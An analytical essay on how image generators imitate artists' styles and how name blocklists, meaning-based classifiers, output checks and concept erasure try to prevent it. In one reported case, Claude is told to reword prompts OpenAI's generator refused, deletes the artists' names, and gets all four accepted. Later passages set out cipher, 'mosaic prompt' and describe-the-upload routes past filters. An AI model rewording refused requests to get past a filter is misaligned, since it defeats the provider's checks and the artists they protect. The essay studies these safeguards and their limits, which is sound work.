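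This strongly affects tests of generated pictures. Frochte asked four recent generators (Seedream 5.5, FLUX 3, Kling 3 Omni and Nano Banana 2) for pictures in the styles of eight artists. Each prompt gave the artist's name, the technique and the subject of a real work. For four artists whose works the score separates well, it ranked the intended artist first among all 89 for 88 of 95 pictures. For four artists from the other group, including Levitan, it ranked the intended artist first for 1 of 92.

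The generators may have imitated both groups equally well. The score had almost the same problem with the artists' real works, ranking the correct artist first for 23 of 24 works in the first group and 2 of 24 in the second. Correcting for how tightly each artist's works cluster hardly helped, raising the second group's result from 1 to 3 of 92. Someone who used this score to test descriptions of Levitan's style would therefore conclude that the descriptions fail, even if the pictures imitated it well.

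A high score can be just as misleading. Frochte repeated the test for Francisco Goya with three of the generators, leaving out his name and keeping only the technique and the subject. Goya still ranked first for all 18 pictures, because they looked like etchings. All of his works in the collection were etchings, and few of the other artists were represented mainly by prints, so an etching in anybody's style would probably have been matched to him too.

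Frans Hals, the Dutch portrait painter, is a fairer test because most of the other artists also worked in oils. He ranked first for 16 of 18 pictures when the prompt included his name, and for 10 when it did not.

This is the closest thing to a direct measurement for a painter, and it suggests that a description can do over half of what a name does, even when it doesn't mention Hals's loose brushwork. But the prompts took their subjects from his paintings, and the score depends on subject as well as style. A man in seventeenth-century Dutch dress may be enough to put Hals ahead of artists who never painted such people. The test also had no plain prompt for comparison, so we can't calculate the share recovered, and 18 pictures of one artist's subjects is a very small sample.

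Human judges don't easily recognise an artist's style. Somepalli and colleagues asked 30 untrained people to pick which of four pictures was by the same artist as another picture, and the participants did worse than most of the image encoders.

### What twelve artists thought of their imitations

Artists are probably the best judges of whether a picture looks like their work. In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) used three works by each of 12 contemporary artists and had ChatGPT make two new pictures based on each work. *Back to Back with a Copy* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, July 2026) repeated the experiment with a newer Gemini model. Both experiments used uploads of the original works, so the prompts needed neither names nor descriptions. The artists graded from 1 to 10 how far they recognised their own artistic language in the results. The average was 3.58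 for ChatGPT and 4.99 for Gemini.

These grades are low for models that were given the original works. A written description of the same works would contain less information and probably do worse. A description might do better for a famous painter, because a few words can be enough for the model to use what it learned from thousands of paintings in its training data. For most of these 12 artists, the model may have had little beyond the uploaded picture.

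Some of what the models missed would be hard to put in a short prompt. Ciprian Mureşan's *Pioneers* shows communist youth as rebels and villains to mock Romanian propaganda of the 1980s. Both models turned them into ordinary patriotic drummers. Ion Grigorescu thought Gemini had followed the concept and composition of his work but failed in spirit, technique and style. Philip Patkowitsch, by contrast, complained that the pictures reused parts of his originals and might infringe his copyright.

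The researchers also compared the pictures using five image encoders. In both studies, the new pictures were close to the originals in colour and texture but not in composition. The researchers treated this as a weakness of the models, although their prompt had asked for a different composition.

The first study also claimed that measurements from one encoder, VGG19, matched the artists' grades almost perfectly. ChatGPT's average grade of 3.58 out of 10 converts to a distance of 0.642, and VGG19 had measured 0.648 for the first picture made from each work. The match was probably a coincidence, because Gemini's better grade converts to a distance of about 0.50, yet VGG19's average distance rose from 0.674 for ChatGPT to 0.699 for Gemini.

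### Van Gogh in words

Vincent van Gogh's paintings are in the public domain, and OpenAI let ChatGPT use his name even in 2023, so nobody needs to get round a filter to imitate him. He is still a useful example because people describe his style so often. Moayeri and colleagues mention wavy lines, bright unblended colours and choppy, textured brushwork. A description can include these traits and a few others, but each leaves something out:

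| Trait | What a short description can include | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Strong blues against yellows | How much of each, and the dark browns of his early work |
| Brushwork | Thick paint in short, curved strokes | How the strokes change direction across a field, a face or a sky |
| Line | Dark outlines and wavy contours | Which shapes he bent and which he left straight |
| Subject | Cypresses, wheat fields, night skies | How he would have painted something he never saw |

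The details a description omits matter less if its words lead the model to Van Gogh anyway. "Swirling night sky" and "thick impasto" probably appear more often in captions of his paintings than in captions of anyone else's. If so, they work as indirect anchors, just as "videogame, plumber" produces Mario, and the model can supply the direction of the strokes even though the prompt doesn't mention it.

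Using Van Gogh's name doesn't reliably produce his whole style either. Xing, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Starry Night*, August 2026) gave four models 1,000 prompts for ordinary scenes in his style, without specifying a period or motif. Three volunteers checked each picture for stock features that the prompt hadn't requested, and a feature counted if at least two of them saw it. About 55% of the pictures had a swirling sky like the one in *The Starry Night*, and about 52% had a saturated blue and yellow palette whatever the scene. About 26% had uniformly heavy paint, and 17% had added cypresses.

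Van Gogh's name often makes a model produce a stock version of his style, which is also the easiest version to describe. A description might recover nearly everything the model produces from his name and still fall well short of his paintings.

For his less familiar work, a description might work better than the name alone. A user who wants something like the still lifes from his Paris period could ask for muted earth tones and directional brushstrokes, without the blue and yellow. Xing and colleagues built a system that works partly like this. It turns a request into explicit choices about period, colour and brushwork, with a list of clichés to avoid, and they found that it improved the likeness to the artist's style. But the system can also give the generator pieces of real paintings as references, so the improvement can't be attributed to the description alone.

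Frochte's results for an older model, FLUX.1-dev, are consistent with this. Van Gogh ranked first among the 89 artists for under 3% of the images generated with his name in the prompt. His name may have had little effect on the images, or the model may have produced clichés that most people would recognise but that differ from most of his work.

OpenAI published two images of cats, one made with Picasso's name in the prompt and one without. The prompt without the name describes too little of his style, since its abstract features and bright colours would suit Joan Miró or Wassily Kandinsky just as well. The pair can only show what the name adds, and OpenAI didn't compare either image with a real Picasso. Someone who wanted Picasso's style would probably ask for cubism, sharp angles and a face seen from two sides at once. That might produce something closer to Georges Braque instead, since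 Somepalli and colleagues found that their encoder confused the two painters.

### Which artists are most exposed

A description can get a model to imitate an artist only if the model has learned the artist's style and the words point to that artist more than to others. Fame and plentiful captions help the model learn the style. When Moayeri and colleagues used artists' names in prompts, their classifier recognised 16 of the artists in at least 75% of the pictures generated from their names. These included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, but also two living artists, the photographer Cindy Sherman and the surrealist painter Jacek Yerka.

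The second condition depends on how well words can distinguish the style from others. Van Gogh probably meets both conditions better than almost anyone. Monet is about as famous, but "impressionist riverside in soft light" also fits Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, whom Somepalli and colleagues' encoder often confused with him. A name filter might therefore protect Monet's style better than Van Gogh's.

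How well a model reproduces a style also depends on the range of the artist's subjects. When Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for dogs in various artists' styles, it tended to reproduce the style better for artists with varied work, such as Picasso, than for those with a narrow range, such as Antoine Blanchard, who painted Paris streets. These prompts used names, but descriptions probably have the same difficulty with subjects unlike the artist's own.

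Artists are least exposed to imitation if they have few captioned pictures, like Robert Goodnough, who has 57, or if their style resembles that of many others. For example, a description of Levitan's work will tend to produce a Russian forest that could as easily be Shishkin's.

But an artist whose style is hard to identify can still lose income. A publisher who needs a picture of a misty birch forest may not care whose work it resembles. A living painter in a crowded genre can lose that commission to an image generated from a prompt that captures nothing personal about the painter's style, and no name filter will prevent it.

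### Descriptions that cost almost nothing

Users once needed some knowledge of art or music to write a good description, but a language model can now write one in seconds. Nagarajan and Dong used the same instructions for every musician, changing only the name. They published sample descriptors for ten artists, including Taylor Swift, Drake and The Beatles.

Anand, who keeps an online gallery of style prompts, asked Claude for 30 comic styles that would evoke their sources without naming them. A later version included some names, and OpenAI's image generator refused four prompts that mentioned artists or works, including Robert Crumb and Frank Miller's *Sin City*. Anand had told Claude to reword any refused prompt so that it had the same effect. Claude deleted the names and kept the descriptions, and the generator accepted all four prompts. Anand didn't measure how close the new pictures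 came to Crumb's or Miller's work.

Descriptions written by a language model can introduce clichés. Every picture in the style of *Amar Chitra Katha*, an Indian comic series, showed people with several arms, although most of the series' characters have two. Anand asked Claude to look for stereotypes like this, and Claude rewrote the prompt.

A user could repeat this process, letting a language model look at each picture and revise the description until the likeness improved. That would probably raise *s*, the success rate of descriptions, above that of a single attempt. Using a language model also affects *r*, the share of refused users who try again. People who type their own prompts may give up after a refusal, but Claude had instructions to try again every time, so *r* is close to 1 for users who work like Anand.

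## Classifiers that judge the meaning of a prompt or the finished picture

Anand's four refused prompts went through once Claude had deleted the artists' names. To block them, OpenAI would have needed a system that recognised Robert Crumb's or Frank Miller's style from the description or the picture. People who want companies to judge meaning assume a classifier can do this.

### How a classifier compares a prompt with a barred concept

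A blocklist compares letters, whereas a prompt classifier usually compares the numbers that a text encoder produces. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) combines the two by keeping a list of barred concepts and checking whether a prompt is close in meaning to any of them.

Take the barred concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered". The generator's own text encoder converts both into numbers, with a separate set for each word or part of a word. A small added network then gives more weight to the parts of the prompt that relate to the concept, so "murdered" counts for a lot and "a man gets" for little. It condenses the concept *c* into one list of numbers, h(*c*), and the prompt *p* into another, h(*p*, *c*). The system blocks the prompt if, for any concept on the list,

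1 − cos(h(*c*), h(*p*, *c*)) < γ

Here cos is the cosine similarity used earlier to compare words with characters' names, and γ is a threshold the company chooses. Raising γ blocks more of the prompts that should be blocked, but also more that should not.

To train the added network, Liu and colleagues had a language model write an unsafe prompt for each concept and a safe version of it, such as "a man gets kissed". Training moves the unsafe prompt closer to the concept and the safe version further away. The company can later add a concept to the list without retraining the network, which would help artists who ask for protection.

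Pairing each barred prompt with a safe version for training would be difficult for styles. A writer can make a prompt about a murder safe by removing the murder and keeping the rest, but no single word in "misty castle, warm light, loose oil brushwork" makes it a request for Rutkowski's style. If the training data labels the whole description as barred, the network learns to block requests for misty castles.

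Other designs have the same difficulty. *SafeGuider* (2025) uses a small model, rather than a list of concepts, to give each prompt a safety score. The model's input is the set of numbers for the marker that ends the prompt, which summarise the whole text. The training data included 8,585 prompts with substituted words and 2,000 with inserted symbols, so the classifier learned from people's attempts to disguise unsafe requests. *AMCR* (2025) splits a prompt into parts and scores the copyright risk of each. One of its examples is "a man wearing a cartoon mouse costume at an amusement park", which can produce something very like a protected character, but a parent who just wants a picture of a family day out might type the same words.

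### Harmless requests close to the line

In *Keep It CALM* (2026), Park, Lee and Shim trained a simple classifier on the numerical output of a text encoder to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones. It caught 94.5% of unsafe terms that weren't in its training data and wrongly flagged only 3.4% of ordinary terms. But it also flagged 27.0% of harmless terms that are close in meaning to unsafe ones, from areas such as combat sports, historical conflict and medical emergencies.

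A classifier for styles would have to separate prompts for a protected artist from similar but harmless ones, such as prompts for other fantasy painters or for no particular painter. This would probably be even harder than separating "murder" from "medical emergency", since anyone can state how those two differ. Park and colleagues also found that the encoder's numerical representations of different kinds of unsafe content were no more alike than those of unrelated harmless subjects. Protected styles are unlikely to be more alike than that, so a company would probably need a separate boundary for each artist.

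Classifiers can do much better when the prompts contain names. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba built *InGuard*, a small classifier trained on the numbers from each generator's own text encoder. Across five generators, it identified the right character, or correctly found none, in about 98% to 99% of prompts. Across all its categories, which also include pornography and gore, it raised false alarms on 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts. Two classifiers that used separate language models raised them on 8.0% and 13.1%.

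However, every character-related prompt that the system was supposed to catch included the name of one of five characters, such as Elsa or SpongeBob. Descriptions of lookalikes counted as harmless, and the classifier learned to let them through. That policy is reasonable for a company worried about mistaken refusals, but it means the 98% figure is evidence only that the classifier can recognise names in context, not that it could recognise Elsa, let alone a painter, from a description.

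### A language model as judge

A company can instead give a language model the prompt and the company's policy, and ask whether the request breaks the policy. The model can use facts that aren't in the prompt, so it may identify "the Polish painter who does castles for fantasy card games" as Rutkowski. It can also use earlier messages in the conversation. If a user asks for Rutkowski's style, is refused and then asks for a misty castle in loose oils, the first request makes the purpose of the second fairly clear. A classifier that checks each prompt separately can't take the first request into account.

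Liu and colleagues objected that these classifiers need a lot of computing power. This matters less than it did in 2024, since OpenAI now runs one on every request to its image generator. The harder problem is that when a user starts a new conversation, or never tries the artist's name, the classifier has only the description to assess.

When a judge infers a name, the company can change the prompt instead of refusing it. *CopyJudge* (2025) tested this on DALL·E 3 with prompts that lead to a copy without naming the protected work or its author. Adding "without" and the work's name to these prompts made the images less similar to the work while keeping them faithful to the request. For the misty castle, this could be a gentler response than a refusal, provided that the judge has inferred the right painter.

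Language models that can interpret pictures can also judge the result, but they tend to flag too many pictures. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on pictures of well-known characters and on deliberately similar pictures that didn't show them. According to Hoag and colleagues' summary, the models generally caught more than 80% of the pictures that showed the characters, but fewer than 60% of the pictures they flagged actually showed them. They often focused on one feature rather than the whole picture. Sony AI's newer detector classified 67.7% of its test pictures correctly and also tended to flag too many.

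*From Imitation to Innovation* (2025) asked models to judge possible copyright problems in pairs of artworks, and the best of them, GPT-4o, agreed with human experts only 42% of the time. With only two possible answers, tossing a coin would be expected to do better. The low score may be due as much to the question or the experts' labels as to GPT-4o.

### How an output classifier works

An output classifier usually has two parts. An image encoder turns the finished picture into numbers, and a small model turns those numbers into a score. The company blocks pictures that score above a threshold.

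OpenAI described how it built a classifier for sexual imagery in DALL·E 3. It used CLIP's image encoder without changing it and trained a small model on top. The first version learned from pictures labelled by their prompts, which produced many wrong labels. OpenAI then used a Microsoft image-checking service to relabel the pictures, after people had reviewed 1,024 of them to choose a threshold. The classifier still missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To fix this, OpenAI pasted patches of sexual images into harmless ones, covering 20% of the picture. It also pasted harmless patches into other pictures so that the model wouldn't simply learn to detect pasting.

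On 64 especially hard pictures, these and other changes raised the number caught from 1 to 50. On another test, the share of harmless pictures wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while the share of sexual pictures caught barely fell. Output classifiers can therefore improve a great deal, but OpenAI needed a large set of examples and people who could say which ones were sexual. To catch imitations of Rutkowski's style, it would need someone who could say which pictures were too close to his.

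A classifier can also check a picture before the generator has finished it. Many newer generators work by predicting a direction *v* from noise towards a finished picture. If *t* runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture, and *xₜ* is the unfinished version, a rough preview of the result is

preview = *xₜ* + (1 − *t*) · *v*

*InGuard* trained a detector on such previews. It scored within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of a detector that checked finished pictures when it used previews from about halfway through generation, and it saved at least half of the generation steps on the requests it stopped. The detector was trained to find nudity, gore and five cartoon characters, which a rough preview can show. Brushwork might not be visible until later, because generators tend to form a picture's layout before its fine texture.

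### Faces in DALL·E 3

OpenAI added an output classifier for public figures because its list of names wasn't enough. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a recognisable person from a prompt as vague as "a famous pop-star", and testers could make it draw particular people by using keywords that hinted at them.

OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts that asked for public figures. In the early version, 2.5% of the resulting pictures contained one. After OpenAI added refusals, a longer blocklist, prompt rewriting and the output classifier, none did. With the same safeguards, 0.7% of prompts from the early trial still produced a public figure.

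These results are good evidence for using several controls together. They don't show how much the output classifier achieved alone, because OpenAI introduced it alongside the others.

### What OpenAI's checks caught in 2026

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, has the best recent figures from a system in public use. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce pictures that broke its rules and let the generator make the pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which ones broke the rules. It then measured how many of those each check would have caught, whether the check judged the prompt or the picture.

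| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |

Checking the picture worked better than checking the prompt in both modes. The gap was much larger in thinking mode, where the prompt check missed more than half of the violating pictures. OpenAI explains that the thinking model produced fewer violations because it often turns a bad request into a safe one. The remaining violations may have come from subtler prompts, which would explain why both checks did worse on them.

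The two checks also made mostly different mistakes. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of the violating pictures and the image check missed 12.7%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have missed the same 2.9% of pictures (0.228 × 0.127), and the actual figure was 3.9%. In thinking mode, the expected figure was 12.0% and the actual figure was 12.5%. A second check is therefore very useful even when it is the weaker one.

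This benefit may not carry over to styles, for which the card gives no figure. A check on the finished picture can catch violence that wasn't apparent from the prompt. But if a picture could be by either of two Russian landscape painters, a prompt for "a misty birch forest" doesn't help identify which one it imitates, so both checks would fail on the same request. The card also doesn't include the number of acceptable pictures the checks would have blocked, which artists and users need to know too.

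### Can a classifier name the artist?

Su and colleagues tested something much closer to style, namely whether a program could tell from a picture alone which artist's name the prompt had contained. They used their 1.95 million generated pictures, which cover 110 artists. The training pictures included 100 of these artists, and the researchers kept the other 10 aside to test whether the methods worked on new artists.

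They compared several methods. The simplest use a general image encoder such as CLIP to find the most similar picture in a reference collection. CSD, the style score that Frochte later examined, works the same way but uses an encoder trained on style. An ordinary classifier chooses from a fixed list of artists. A "prototypical network" learns to place each generated picture close to the average of the artist's real works, so a company can add a new artist by supplying reference pictures.

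These are the percentages of SDXL pictures for which each method chose the right artist:

| Method | 100 known artists, simple prompts | 100 known artists, complex prompts | 10 new artists, simple prompts | 10 new artists, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.4 | 22.8 | 78.5 | 35.3 |
| CSD | 66.4 | 30.1 | 84.6 | 44.4 |
| Prototypical network | 74.9 | 40.3 | 75.5 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | 76.4 | 40.7 | not possible | not possible |
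| Guessing | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The results for new artists look better only because the methods had 10 names to choose from instead of 100. In a harder test with Midjourney pictures and 96 new artists, CSD was right 42.8% of the time and the prototypical network 16.8%, although the network had done better than CSD on the artists it was trained on. Training on more prompts improved the network's results for those artists but not for new ones.

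Mixed styles were even harder to identify. When a prompt named two or three artists, the researchers scored how high each method ranked the right names, with 100 as a perfect score. For known artists and simple prompts, the prototypical network scored 77.6 with two names and 61.9 with three. With complex prompts, it scored 45.1 and 35.3. A user could exploit this by asking for a mixture of Rutkowski's style and those of two other painters, though the result would look less like Rutkowski's work.

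A classifier can recognise a style without being told the artist's name, at least for a list of popular artists and pictures in which the style is obvious. This is an advantage over a blocklist. The results for complex prompts are less discouraging than they look, because the test scores the classifier against the name the user typed. If a long prompt names Mucha but asks for a realistic 3D render, and his style hardly shows in the picture, the test counts it as an error when the classifier doesn't name him, even though the classifier has judged the picture correctly.

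The more serious limitation is that every artist's picture in the test came from a prompt that named the artist. Pictures made from descriptions of a style may show fewer of the artist's own habits and more that other artists share. The test doesn't show how many of these pictures a classifier would catch.

A company would also have to do a lot of work for each image generator. A network trained only on real artworks identified the known artists 16.5% of the time, compared with 43.9% for one trained on generated pictures. Adding pictures from one generator didn't improve results on another. This is a bigger problem for a stock-image site, which receives pictures from many sources, than for OpenAI, which could train a classifier on its own generator's output. But OpenAI would have to make new training pictures whenever the generator changed, and if the new generator ignored artists' names,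 prompts containing them would no longer produce useful training examples.

### Why a style has no clear edge

Most people can agree on what nudity is, even if they disagree about some nude paintings, and a face belongs to a person. A style has no such boundary, because painters learn from each other and movements consist of artists who paint alike. Frochte's measurements showed how much the styles of painters such as Levitan and Shishkin overlap.

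Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, shows that recognising a style and recognising an artist are partly separate tasks. Ashton took 320 paintings from four movements, with eight artists in each, and used a program to assign each painting to a movement based on the five paintings most similar to it. The program was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 77% when it could not compare a painting with others by the same artist. For Surrealism, accuracy fell from 71% to 51%.

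Some of the program's apparent ability to recognise movements came from recognising painters. It matched Arshile Gorky's works to Gorky 90% of the time, but when it had none of his other works for comparison, it recognised them as Abstract Expressionism only 20% of the time. By contrast, it recognised Cubism well but had trouble telling individual Cubists apart.

A classifier might protect someone like Gorky without blocking much else. It would work less well for a living Cubist, because a strict threshold would flag Cubist pictures in general and a loose one would miss many imitations. Ashton's collection is small, but the same problem would arise for any painter whose pupils paint as the teacher does, and a company might have to decide whether the pupils may use their own style.

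Better models won't remove this difficulty, though they may recognise artistic traits very well. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) extracted the visual concepts that models used to predict the style of artworks and showed them to art historians. The historians found most of the concepts coherent, and judged most of those used for a given artwork relevant to its style. A model can therefore identify the relevant traits in a painting, but the company has to decide how many of them another person may use.

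### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a fairly accurate classifier will make many mistakes if few requests are of the kind it is meant to catch. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, and 1% are attempts to imitate the style of a particular living artist. Suppose also that a classifier catches 80% of those 10,000 requests and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000. It flags 8,000 requests correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so only about 14% of its flags are right.

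In general, if *q* is the share of requests that seek a living artist's style, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other requests that it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

*q* × *c* / (*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f*)

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.5% of other requests, about 62% of its flags would be right. If 25% of requests asked for a living artist's style, 84% of its flags would be right even with the original error rate. About a quarter of the Midjourney prompts in Su and colleagues' sample named an artist, but many of those artists were dead, and prompts probably name artists less often on services that discourage it.

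An error rate of 5% may be optimistic. Su and colleagues also tested whether classifiers could distinguish pictures prompted to imitate artists whose work might still be in copyright from those prompted to imitate artists whose work is in the public domain. With complex prompts, the ordinary classifier caught 81.2% of the first group, close to the 80% in the example. Its reported precision implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the second group. These pictures were harder to judge than a typical birthday card because they all imitated somebody, but people who like painting ask for pictures like these.

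A company can make mistakes less harmful by changing a picture instead of refusing it. *InGuard* adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt when it detects a possible problem, and blocks only the more serious cases. It blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, while a conventional pair of prompt and image classifiers refused 9.3% to 10.6%. If the method were applied to styles, though, the alteration would remove the light or brushwork an innocent user had asked for.

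### The argument that no filter can fully judge meaning

Some researchers argue that filters of this kind must fail in some cases, however good they become. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made this argument about language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They call a filter semantic if it tries to block text based on its meaning, whatever the wording.

Part of their argument relies on Rice's theorem, a computer science result from the 1950s. It states that no procedure can decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A language model can write programs, and instructions that work like programs, so no filter can decide in every case whether such text would do something forbidden.

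The researchers also describe how a user can teach a capable model a cipher and ask it to reply in that cipher. A filter without the key cannot distinguish an encoded recipe from an encoded threat. In another technique, "mosaic prompts", a user splits a forbidden task into harmless questions, asks them separately and combines the answers. The filter passes every answer because each is harmless on its own.

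Rice's theorem doesn't apply to image generators that produce digital pictures of a fixed size. Such pictures have a limited number of pixels and colours, so the number of possible pictures is finite, though enormous. In principle, somebody could label every one by style, but people wouldn't agree on the labels.

Ciphers are also less useful here, because the user wants a picture to look at. If a language model decodes a secret prompt before passing it to the generator, the company can check both the decoded text and the finished picture. A user might persuade a system with programming tools to scramble the picture so that the user can unscramble it at home, but the company could check the picture before the system scrambles it.

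Mosaic prompts are a more serious threat, and they are well suited to imitating styles. A user could ask for a castle, then a brooding sky, then a sheet of loose oil brushwork, and combine them in an editing program. Each request is harmless on its own, and the company never receives the final picture. If the user combines the pieces inside ChatGPT, an output classifier can still check the result.

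The argument shows that a determined user can sometimes get past any filter that judges meaning, but not how often this happens or how much effort it takes, so such filters may still be useful. OpenAI's two checks together caught 96.1% of the violating pictures in standard mode, even though OpenAI had written the prompts to cause violations. An artist who mainly wants to discourage casual imitation might be happy with a much lower figure, if the classifier could recognise the style without blocking too many other people.

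### Uploaded pictures

A user can avoid describing a style by uploading an artist's painting and typing "make another one like this". The text contains neither the artist's name nor any traits of the style, so neither a blocklist nor a text classifier can identify the artist or style from it. The ChatGPT and Gemini experiments with twelve contemporary artists used uploaded images, though many of the artists didn't find the results very close to their own work.

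In OpenAI's Images 2.0, the model that judges finished pictures also judges any picture the user uploads, and it can stop the request before generation begins. The card doesn't report separately how well this check works.

Uploads may be easier to control than descriptions because the company can compare an uploaded copy of a published painting with a collection of known works. As with the audio fingerprinting that Napster adopted, the company would be looking for copies, so it wouldn't have to decide where a style begins. But the collection would have to include the painting, and the system would have to match it even if the upload was cropped or photographed at an angle.

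A match also doesn't identify the person uploading the picture. Rutkowski might want a variation on his own castle painting, and a museum might want a poster based on a painting it has licensed. The company would need a way for artists to prove who they are, or it would block the people it was trying to protect.

A user whose upload is blocked can ask a language model to describe the painting and then use the description as a prompt. *InGuard* built its test prompts in much this way, by having a model describe real pictures, including their style and layout. The generators reproduced many elements of the originals from the text. The artist's painting never reaches the image service, so the company again has only the description and the resulting picture to judge.

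## Removing a style from the model itself

If a generator couldn't imitate Greg Rutkowski, nobody would need to decide whether a request for a misty castle was a request for his style. Developers can try to remove an artist's style by taking the artist's name out of the captions, leaving the artist's pictures out of the training data, or editing the trained model. Each method can stop the name from producing the style, but it is much less clear that any of them stops a description from producing it, and researchers have seldom checked.

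### Taking names out of the captions

Replacing artists' names with descriptions in the captions leaves the paintings in the training data. This makes the names less effective in prompts, but it may well make the descriptions more effective.

Something like this may have happened with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which barely respond to artists' names. But the filtering that Su and colleagues suspected could have removed pictures as well as names. Prompting both models with descriptions of artists whose names no longer work would help settle the question, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

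Stable Diffusion 2.1 is better documented because its training data were public. Verma and colleagues found higher imitation thresholds for this version than for version 1.5, and they thought its new text encoder explained the difference. As evidence, they reported that all the models in the first series had almost the same threshold for politicians' faces. But version 2.1 also had a larger training set, so the encoder may not be the whole explanation.

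The best-known artists' names still had a strong effect. Somepalli and colleagues found that asking version 2.1 for a painting in Warhol's style always produced a version of his *Marilyn Diptych*, and every prompt with Klimt's name produced *The Kiss*. When they asked for a woman in the style of Thomas Kinkade, who was known for cottages, the model drew cottages and gardens instead. The change of encoder therefore worked like a filter on artists' names that let the best-known ones through.

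### Leaving the pictures out

Excluding an artist's pictures from the training data goes further, because the network can't learn from paintings it isn't trained on. But keeping each artist below Verma and colleagues' thresholds of a couple of hundred pictures may not be enough. They counted only pictures whose captions named the artist, so the thresholds apply to requests that use the name. When a request describes the style instead, the model can draw on every training painting with suitable words in its caption, whoever made it.

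Finding an artist's pictures is also difficult. Searching the captions for "Nicolas Toussaint Charlet", a French painter, finds 78 pictures, while searching for "Nicolas Toussaint" finds 533. Name searches also miss copies that people have posted without crediting the artist.

Even if a developer found every picture Rutkowski had made and removed it from the training data, a model would still learn parts of his style from other people's pictures. Fans copy his paintings, and some mention him in their captions. Users of earlier generators made huge numbers of imitations, many of which are now on the web under his name. Other fantasy artists paint the same dragons and castles for the same games, and the older landscape painters he resembles used similar light. A model trained on these pictures could probably still produce a castle that reminded people of Rutkowski, though it might miss his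 more personal habits.

Some artists would accept that result, since they object to companies training on their work without permission. A developer who licensed every picture would fully resolve that complaint, even if the model could still imitate an artist who had refused to license their work.

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) took exclusion much further in *Opt-In Art* by training a generator almost entirely on photographs. They removed pictures whose captions mentioned art, then used CLIP to find and remove others that looked like art. This left 9.1 million pictures. A manual check of 10,000 of them found about 70 that still contained some artwork, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, whereas the researchers estimated that about a third of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contained art. They also replaced the CLIP text encoder with BERT, a language model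 trained only on text, so that the encoder couldn't bring in anything learned from paintings.

Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. They trained a small set of added weights to link a new phrase to the artist's style, with a second training goal that kept the model's predictions unchanged when the phrase was absent. In a survey, 42 people compared images by how close they were to the artist's style. They preferred the fine-tuned model's images to those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name 76.2% of the time, but preferred them only 31.5% of the time to those of a method that used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to copy style from a reference picture. Training on a lot of art still helps, but a model can learn a recognisable style without it.

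The researchers also estimated which training pictures had contributed most to some of the results. For a picture in Picasso's style, the top five all came from the small set of paintings. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Roy Lichtenstein, the top contributors were photographs. The model had apparently learned much of what it needed about colour and shape from ordinary photographs, which no developer could leave out.

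The original photograph-only model probably couldn't have produced Van Gogh's brushwork from a description, although Ren and colleagues don't report trying. If so, a developer can remove a style from a model by excluding nearly all art from the training data, but few companies would sell an image generator that couldn't produce paintings. Excluding selected artists is more realistic, but it leaves work by their imitators and related painters in the training data.

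### How concept erasure works

Retraining a large model every time an artist objects would be very expensive. Concept erasure changes a finished model instead. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that most methods train the model to treat the unwanted concept as something neutral, such as a general category or an empty prompt. The prompt "a castle by Van Gogh" then produces roughly the same picture as "a castle" or "a painting of a castle".

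*Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early methods, which date from 2023 and 2024. ESD trains a copy of the model to move away from what the original would have drawn for the unwanted prompt, which is like building a negative prompt into the weights. Concept Ablation trains the model to respond to that prompt with what it would draw for a replacement concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new weights directly, without training. Later methods such as MACE aimed to remove many concepts from one model.

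UCE is the easiest to follow. A table of weights called a matrix converts the text encoder's numbers for a word into signals for the image network. Let W₀ be the original matrix and W the edited one. Let *c* be the numbers for "Van Gogh", *c*\* those for a neutral replacement such as "painting", and *p* those for a concept the developer wants to keep. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write the goal as making this total as small as possible:

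‖W*c* − W₀*c*\*‖² + Σ ‖W*p* − W₀*p*‖²

The sum covers every concept on the list to keep. The first part is small if the edited model processes "Van Gogh" as the original processed "painting", and the second is small if those concepts work as before. An exact formula gives the best W, so the edit takes seconds.

The formula also helps to explain why a description might survive. In the simplest case, with nothing on the list to keep, the method that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues propose changes the signal for any other text *p* as follows:

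W*p* = W₀*p* + [(*c* · *p*) / ‖*c*‖²] × W₀(*c*\* − *c*)

The fraction in brackets measures how much the numbers for *p* overlap with those for the artist's name. It is 1 for the name itself, so the edit replaces "Van Gogh" with "painting" completely. If the numbers for "swirling sky, thick paint" had an overlap of 0.2, the description would get a fifth of the correction. With no overlap, the edit would not change the description.

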